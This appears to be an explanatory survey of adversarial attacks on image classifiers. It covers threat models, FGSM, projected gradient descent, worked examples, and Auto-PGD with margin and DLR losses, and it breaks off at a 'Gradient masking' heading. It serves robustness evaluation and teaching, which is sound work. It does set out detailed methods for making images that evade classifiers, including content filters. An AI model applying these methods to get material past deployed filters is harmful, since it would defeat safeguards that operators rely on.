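# Projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers and their augmentation-aware variants

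## What is an adversarial image, and what is the attacker allowed to do?

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. To a person, it looks mostly the same as the original. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of categories. Attackers commonly make adversarial images by projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to change the pixels in many small steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. Augmentation-aware variants work the same way but compute each gradient on randomly resized, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the image.

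The obvious reason to study these attacks is security, since someone may want to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason, which is to find rare failures. A system that fails once in a billion random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests. Someone who searches for the failure deliberately is much more likely to find it.

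### From pixels to a loss

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of 3hw, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change a file can record is 1/255 of the range.

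The network turns this vector x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z(1) to z(C) for C classes. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(C)))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p. Most work measures how wrong that prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class. Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Softmax gives it a probability of about 0.87, so the loss is 0.14. If an attacker can shift the logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the correct class's probability falls to 0.37, the second class wins with 0.60, and the loss rises to about 1.0.

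Training and attacking both use the gradient of this loss, but with respect to different variables. Training holds the images fixed, computes how a small change in each of the network's weights, written θ, would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. The gradient with respect to the input has the same shape as the image, with one number per pixel value, and the sign of each number shows whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working derivatives backwards through a network, computes both gradients.

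### The attacker's problem

Write δ for the change that the attacker adds to the image. The problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel value.

The first constraint keeps the altered image within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. The second keeps it a valid image, since no screen can show a pixel brighter than white. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) includes both constraints, though many papers leave the second unstated.

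The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is a reasonable proxy for that. With C classes, a loss above log C means the correct class has a probability below 1/C, so another class must have a higher probability and the label is wrong. A loss below log 2 means the correct class has a probability above one half, so the label is correct. For ten classes, these thresholds are about 2.30 and 0.69, and between them the label can be right or wrong.

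The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with an L∞ budget may change every value in the image at once, each by up to ε:

| Budget ε | Share of the full range | A stored value of 120 may become | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 | white-box tests on ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 112 to 128 | white-box tests on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels, 10 classes) |
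| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 | transfer attacks on ImageNet-type photographs |

The two smaller budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended networks. The largest comes from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. On photographs, the transfer literature allows a budget four times as large as the leaderboard's, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

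The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench sets an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. This allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value, or a change of half the full range to a single value. A perturbation that changes every value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and a network that withstands one kind of attack may well be vulnerable to the other.

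Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a weighted sum to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose part of the network adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of values even though ε stays fixed. With 150,528 values, weights averaging 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by about 47. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

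The norms still don't model human sight or real attackers well. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a network that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Two papers from 2013

In 2004, researchers were already studying spammers' tricks against linear filters. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, credits two groups with independently discovering the gradient-based attack on neural networks in 2013.

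*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted 2017) describes an attack on a classifier that gives malicious samples positive scores and legitimate ones negative scores. The attacker starts from a malicious sample, steps down the gradient of the score, and projects the result back to the boundary whenever it lies further than a set distance from the start. This is the basic procedure of PGD, apart from the choice of score and distance. On malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Attackers without access to the real classifier trained a substitute on 100 samples and did only slightly worse.

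Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in these tests because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack made progress again. Evading samples had existed all along, but the gradient had not led to them, a condition now known as gradient masking.

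Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label l in advance and looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would produce it, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they used L-BFGS (a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and searched for the weighting that gave the least distortion. They made AlexNet, then a leading network, classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of under two of the 255 brightness levels. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51% despite making the images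 hardly readable.

They also found that images made for one network can fool another, which was the start of transfer attacks. The rates were modest. Images made for a small digit classifier fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, and images made for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise with a larger standard deviation fooled neither.

### What the attacker wants and knows

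A budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. A full threat model, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, also includes the attacker's goal and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular label t, so the attacker minimises the loss for t instead of maximising the loss for the correct label y. Targeted attacks are harder, especially on an unseen network. Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps for untargeted transfer attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

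Attackers differ in what they know about the target network. A white-box attacker knows its structure and weights and can compute its gradients. A query-based attacker cannot compute gradients but can submit images and see either the scores for each class or only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither gradients nor outputs from the target, so they compute the image on their own network, called a surrogate, hoping it will also fool the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the last two cases black box with probing and black box without probing, respectively. NIST uses the term grey-box for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

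The white-box setting is useful as a worst case, although few real attackers have the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. The principle still allows a defence to keep fresh random numbers secret. If a defence shifts each image by a random amount, for example, the attacker may know the range of shifts but not the next shift.

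### The defences

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, turns the attack into part of the lesson. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form, and Goodfellow and colleagues made it cheap with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack; the error of their digit network on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that has lasted:

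minimise over θ the average, over training images, of the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, computes the weight gradient on the resulting images, updates the weights, and repeats. Each round therefore uses gradients with respect to both the image and the weights. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

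Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the image first. Denoising defences try to remove the perturbation, using methods that range from JPEG compression to a trained network. Purification does this with a generative model. The system in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step before classification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the image. Random-transformation defences resize,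 shift or otherwise alter each incoming image by a new random amount. Ensemble defences combine the outputs of several networks, so the attacker has to fool enough of them at once.

### Keeping score

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense used by Croce and colleagues, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this for a large network; with norm-bounded perturbations, the problem is NP-hard even for a single layer. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is. By this measure, the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The average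 robust accuracy over 98 networks is 53.4%.

Work on transfer usually reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the victim misclassifies, but papers differ on which images they count. Suppose a victim classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 100 of those while the other 200 stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 70%. The success rate is 30% over all images, but 12.5% over the images the victim originally got right. Mamede and colleagues use the second measure to separate errors caused by the attack from errors the victim already made. The formula in Wang and colleagues does not exclude images that the victim already misclassified.

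The difference is largest for defended networks, which make more mistakes to begin with. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM, its iterated form and a version with momentum fooled an ordinary network, VGG-16, at rates of 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9%. The same three attacks fooled an adversarially trained network at rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. Because these rates barely change with the attack, they probably consist mostly of images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

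Randomised defences may give the same image different labels on different runs, so "still classified correctly" no longer has a single meaning. Croce and colleagues exclude such networks from their leaderboard, partly for this reason and partly because the randomness makes the attacker's gradients noisy, which can make a network seem more robust than it is.

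## How does projected gradient descent build an adversarial image?

For a deep network, no formula gives the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, but one does exist if a linear approximation replaces the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this easier problem once, while PGD solves it repeatedly, starting each time from the point the previous step reached.

### The single step

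Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with entries g(1) to g(n). If δ is small, then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g(1)δ(1) + g(2)δ(2) + … + g(n)δ(n).

Only the sum depends on δ, so the attacker maximises the sum. An L∞ limit makes this easy, because it binds each pixel value separately: moving one value by the full ε leaves the allowance for all the others untouched. The term g(i)δ(i) cannot exceed ε|g(i)|, and it reaches that size when δ(i) is +ε for a positive g(i) and −ε for a negative one. The best change is therefore

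δ = ε · sign(g),

which is FGSM, as Goodfellow and colleagues derived it. It raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of all the |g(i)|. A pixel value that hardly matters moves just as far as one that matters a great deal, since moving it costs nothing.

Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel value leaves less room for changes to the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ε‖g‖₂, and it reaches that maximum only when δ points in the same direction as the gradient. The best L2 step is therefore δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. For an image of three values with gradient (3, −0.1, 0.5), the L∞ step is (ε, −ε, ε), for a gain of 3.6ε. The L2 step is about (0.99ε, −0.03ε, 0.16ε), for a gain of 3.04ε, nearly all of it from the first value.

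*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that both steps fall short of the best possible change by an amount of order ε², so they are close to optimal when ε is small enough. How small it must be depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the proof does not specify.

FGSM is exact at any ε for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. A convolutional network was also vulnerable. At ε = 0.1 it misclassified 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

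Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as support for their linear explanation, but a later measurement is evidence against it. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces that a straight path through image space crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. The loss might still be roughly straight overall, because the count does not measure how much the slope changes between pieces. But the gradient at the original image seems to be a worse guide in the FGSM direction than in most others.

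In practice, FGSM's single step becomes a problem at larger budgets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 of the 255 brightness levels, but raising the budget to as much as 32 levels lowered accuracy almost no further. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so the best attack can only get stronger as ε grows. FGSM plateaus because its step goes all the way to the edge of the budget, whether or not the loss is still rising there.

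### Many small steps

The remedy in the same paper is to take a short FGSM step, compute a new gradient at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin and his co-authors called this the basic iterative method, and it is also known as I-FGSM. They changed each pixel value by one brightness level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which makes 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. This is enough to move a value from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, with a few steps to spare. For budgets below 48 levels, the resulting images fooled the classifier more often than FGSM images did.

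PGD in its usual form adds a random start and, often, restarts:

1. Draw each δ(i) at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network on x + δ, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get the gradient g at that point.
3. Take a step of size α: replace δ by δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project: if δ has left the ε-ball (the set of all changes within the budget), replace it by the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid range of pixel values.
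6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For training on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 levels with ε = 8 levels. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 starts needs 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM. When computation is limited, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

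Projection is simple under an L∞ limit because it only requires clipping each value of δ to between −ε and ε. The nearest permitted point to δ is the z that minimises (z(1) − δ(1))² + … + (z(n) − δ(n))² with every z(i) between −ε and ε. No constraint links one value to another, so each squared difference can be minimised separately. If δ(i) is within the limits, z(i) equals δ(i). Otherwise, z(i) is the nearer limit. Clipping to the valid range works the same way, and the formula of Kurakin and colleagues combines both steps. For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a stored value of 3 must stay between 0 and 11.

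Projection is less simple for other norms. For L2, the attacker scales the perturbation down until its length is ε. For L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives a procedure that sorts the changes by size, reduces each by the same amount, and sets the smallest to zero. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that established L1 attacks are weaker than they could be because they ignore how the L1 ball intersects the valid range of pixel values. L∞ attacks avoid this problem because the L∞ ball and the valid range are both boxes, so their intersection is also a box.

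### A disputed name

Kurakin and colleagues, in their report on the 2017 competition, call the name "projected gradient descent" confusing because it already referred to a general optimisation method and because I-FGSM also uses the gradient and projects. They say PGD differs from I-FGSM only in starting from a random point, though they grant that this makes the attack significantly better. Mądry and colleagues themselves describe multi-step FGSM, for which they cite earlier work by Kurakin, as "essentially" PGD. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposes a defence, instead uses the term "noisy BIM", where BIM stands for basic iterative method.

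The word "descent" is also inaccurate, because the attack increases the loss. Cevher (2024), in lecture slides, would call the textbook version proximal gradient ascent, and notes that practitioners prefer repeated FGSM steps to it. These objections have not changed usage much. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the name PGD even for an attack that starts from the unaltered image, which makes it identical to I-FGSM.

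### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the attacker changes them by d1 and d2, and the loss is

L = d2 − 50(d1 − 0.03)², with ε = 0.1.

The loss rises steadily with d2 and has a narrow peak at d1 = 0.03. The highest loss in the permitted region is 0.1, at (d1, d2) = (0.03, 0.10).

At the unaltered image, (0, 0), the loss is −0.045 and the gradient is (3, 1). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.1, 0.1). The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. But the step in d1 crosses the ridge and ends far down the other side, so the loss falls to −0.145 and the image becomes easier to classify.

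PGD with α = 0.04, started at (0, 0) to keep the arithmetic simple, goes as follows:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.035 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.08) | (0, 0.08) | 0.035 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (0.04, 0.12) | (0.04, 0.10) | 0.095 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.14) | (0, 0.10) | 0.055 |

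The first step overshoots the ridge by 0.01. The gradient in d1 is now negative, so the second step reverses d1, but every sign step has the same length, and this one overshoots by 0.03 the other way. The third step takes d2 outside the permitted box, and projection returns it to 0.10. From then on, d2 stays at the edge while d1 alternates between 0.04 and 0, and the loss between 0.095 and 0.055.

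An attacker who stops after four steps and keeps the last point gets a worse result than one who stops after three. Keeping the best point seen so far avoids this. A smaller step also helps. With α = 0.01, the attack lands on the ridge after three steps and reaches the maximum after ten. But smaller steps take longer, which is why later attacks adapt the step size as they run. The starting point also matters, though only by luck, since steps of 0.04 from d1 = −0.05 land exactly on 0.03.

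Real attacks behave much like this one. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that attacks that cannot fool the network often end in a cycle on the edge of the ball. The simplest cycle alternates between two points, as in the example. In one run against a CIFAR-10 network, such a cycle began after 845 steps. They also saw cycles of four or more points, mostly on the small CIFAR images.

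Once its starting point is chosen, PGD is deterministic, so an attack that returns to an earlier δ repeats the same steps indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the attack at the first repeated point. This cut the number of gradient computations by about 90% or more on eight of twelve defended networks, without changing any of the robust accuracies. On two CIFAR-100 networks it reduced them by less than 2%, because cycles rarely formed within the 1,000 steps.

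### Do different starts lead to the same place?

The example has a single ridge, so every start ends near the same loss. But a deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs the nearest one might stop on a low peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

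The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles near 90 degrees to one another, and the loss dipped along the line between any two. The attack was therefore finding many different local maxima with nearly the same loss. Some of the successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, in directions that a single FGSM step would never take.

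Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that if PGD cannot fool a network, other attacks that use only the gradient of the loss should not do much better. They conceded that higher, isolated peaks may exist that random starts miss, but argued that other gradient methods would have trouble finding them too.

Their own results on MNIST show that runs reaching similar losses can differ in whether they fool the network. The adversarially trained network was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps, each from its own start. A tester counts an attack on an image as successful if any run fools the network, so where the loss peaks around an image lie close to the decision boundary, reaching a slightly higher peak is enough to change the result.

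The conjecture has held up fairly well on networks trained against PGD. Sixteen months later, *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reported that these networks had an accuracy of 88.79% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10 under newer attacks, compared with 89.3% and 45.8% in the original paper. Restarts seem to matter even less on more recent defended networks. Doldo and colleagues tested seven of them with one run of up to 500 steps and with a version that jumped to a new random start whenever it met a cycle, and the robust accuracy differed by at most 0.34 percentage points. The number of starts may also hardly matter for comparing networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found that one start and five starts of a 10-step L2 attack ranked 20 networks almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

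Logit pairing is a counterexample. This defence penalises the network during training when two paired images, such as a clean image and its adversarial version, have different logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports that the loss surfaces of several such networks contained many local maxima that can trap PGD. The networks looked robust until the attack used a great many random starts. One network had a local maximum at the clean image, so every small step away from it lowered the loss, and even the strongest attack with many restarts had little success there.

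The remaining gap also varies with the dataset. Doldo and colleagues compared robust accuracy under PGD with robust accuracy under RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. The two agreed to within one percentage point on ImageNet for all but one network, within 3 points on CIFAR-10, and within 7 on CIFAR-100. A 7-point gap is too large for an attack that is supposed to represent all the others. The conjecture describes the loss surfaces that PGD training tends to produce, and a tester cannot assume that a new defence has such a surface.

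### Is the sign necessary?

The derivation of FGSM justifies using the sign of the gradient for a single step to the edge of the box, but not for a sequence of short steps. The textbook projected gradient method adds α · g, where g is the gradient itself, before projecting.

Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. In the two-pixel example, raw-gradient steps with α = 0.01 climb to the maximum without oscillating, because the steps in d1 shrink as the slope flattens. With α = 0.03, they move d1 from one edge of the box to the other. Dividing the loss by 1,000 would make the right α for raw-gradient steps 1,000 times larger but would not change sign steps. Loss gradients on real images are tiny and differ from network to network, which makes α hard to choose for raw-gradient steps.

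Sign steps may also cope better with gradients that are erratic in size. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning classifiers had a much larger advantage against L2 PGD, which uses the full gradient, than against L∞ PGD, where the gap never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the sign operation, which it says removes the part of the gradient that the training had disrupted. That is plausible, but changing the norm changes both the step and the set of permitted images, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

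A drawback of using only the gradient's sign is that it discards the magnitude of each component. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared PGD with an attack that uses the raw gradient, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The step size was tuned separately for each method. The raw-gradient attack was ahead for the first three steps and then fell behind. After seven steps, the network was 44.54% accurate under the raw-gradient attack and 43.19% accurate under PGD. By then PGD had pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw-gradient attack.

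Yang and colleagues blame the clipping as much as the gradient. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a pixel value receives a push of +0.3 followed by one of −0.05. Clipping after the first push limits the change to 0.1, so the second push, though much weaker, undoes half of it and leaves 0.05. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total, which here is 0.25. It computes each gradient at the clipped image, adds that gradient to the total, and clips the total itself only at the end, which leaves the change at 0.1.

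RGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 42.88%. Across 19 further comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was never worse than PGD and at best 1.15 percentage points better. Plain raw steps did worse than PGD in 15 of the 19, once by nearly 5 points. So the sign is not necessary, but an attacker who drops it also has to change the projection, and the gain is usually under one point. The raw methods are also harder to tune. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to beyond 30,000 for them, compared with 0.2ε to 2ε for PGD. All these attacks used seven steps, too few to show whether RGD would keep its advantage in a longer run.

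A compromise is to scale each component of the gradient using its history. The sign of g(i) is g(i) divided by its current absolute value. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces that divisor with one built from all the gradients so far, which turns the attack into AdaGrad, a standard training algorithm. The steps then shrink as the gradients accumulate, which would damp the endless back-and-forth in the two-pixel example.

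### Watching the whole run

Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeded in the end. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happened on the way. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and three copies of a small convolutional network: one trained on clean images, one trained against PGD at ε = 0.1, and one trained against PGD at ε = 0.2. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule used three random starts on all 10,000 test images:

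| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the trajectories, Durgule attacked 3,000 images that each network had classified correctly, using one random start per image. At every step, Durgule logged the loss, the angle between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed.

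The clean-trained network's loss rose sharply, while the loss curves of the two robust networks were nearly the same, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. The gradients of the two robust networks differed, but not in a way that would reveal which network was stronger. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.758 for the weaker network, trained at 0.1, and 0.198 for the stronger one, trained at 0.2.

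Durgule found that steps-to-failure, the number of steps until the label first changes, separated the networks best. The clean-trained network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps scattered throughout the run, while on the network trained at 0.2, many images kept their label through all 20 steps. Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves and stable gradients describe the optimisation and do not measure robustness.

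The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Durgule contrasts the similar loss curves with a gap of 60 percentage points in robust accuracy, but that gap is at ε = 0.2. The published curves are for attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. The same objection applies to steps-to-failure. The accuracies in the table imply that about 85% of the correctly classified images should still be classified correctly after the attack at ε = 0.1 on one robust network and about 89% on the other, so the two distributions cannot differ much.

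Steps-to-failure also has an advantage over the other measures, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy for that run. How quickly the other images fail may add little information. Doldo and colleagues, who used the same relative step size of ε/4, found that the median fooled image took two or three steps on all twelve of their defended networks, although their robust accuracy ranged from 39% to 68%.

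## Why does the basic attack sometimes fail, and how did Auto-PGD and AutoAttack repair it?

PGD fails when it finds no adversarial image although one exists within the budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Others occur because some defences produce networks whose gradients don't guide the attack toward adversarial images. The paper introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size and can use a different loss, and AutoAttack, which runs APGD alongside two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients.

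### The fixed step

As the two-pixel example showed, a large step can jump over a ridge, while a small one takes many iterations to reach it. The best step size differs between networks, and the attacker doesn't know it in advance.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes, and those didn't reach a higher final loss. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong, since most of them may not have raised the loss.

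### The vanishing gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇L = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + the sum of p(i) · ∇z(i) over all wrong classes i,

where ∇z(i) is the gradient of logit i. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. That alone would not harm PGD, whose sign steps ignore the gradient's size. The trouble starts when the computer rounds the coefficients to zero.

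Take three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, the first class being correct, and multiply all the logits by 10 and then by 100. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label never changes:

| Logits | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy gradient with respect to each logit | Margin loss | Logit-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −20 | −0.5 |
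| 500, 300, 100 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | −10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | −200 | −0.5 |

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. In the second row, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so its coefficient becomes 0, and the attack raises the second class's score without lowering the correct one's. In the third row, all three coefficients are too small to store, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

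Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective. Even APGD, when it used cross-entropy on the original logits, left the network 79.67% accurate, compared with 81.30% on clean images. The full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

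### Losses that skip the softmax

One remedy is a loss that compares the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

M = max over i ≠ y of z(i) − z(y).

The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither this loss nor cross-entropy. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by that constant, which does not change a sign step unless the numbers become too large or too small to store. The margin loss therefore works under the rescalings in the table, although Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough factor could mask its gradient.

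Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the dependence on scale altogether. Write z[1], z[2], z[3] and so on for the logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i)) / (z[1] − z[3]).

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive factor leaves their ratio unchanged. While the predicted label is correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator also makes the attack favour images where the top two logits are close and the third is well below them, because a small further change then flips the label.

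A targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

DLR(t) = −(z(y) − z(t)) / (z[1] − (z[3] + z[4])/2).

The denominator has to change because it would otherwise equal the numerator when the target class ranked third. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, so its gradient would be zero.

The margin loss and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss usually perform about equally well, but the margin loss sometimes does much worse. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it left robust accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did on the same network, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

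### Gradient masking

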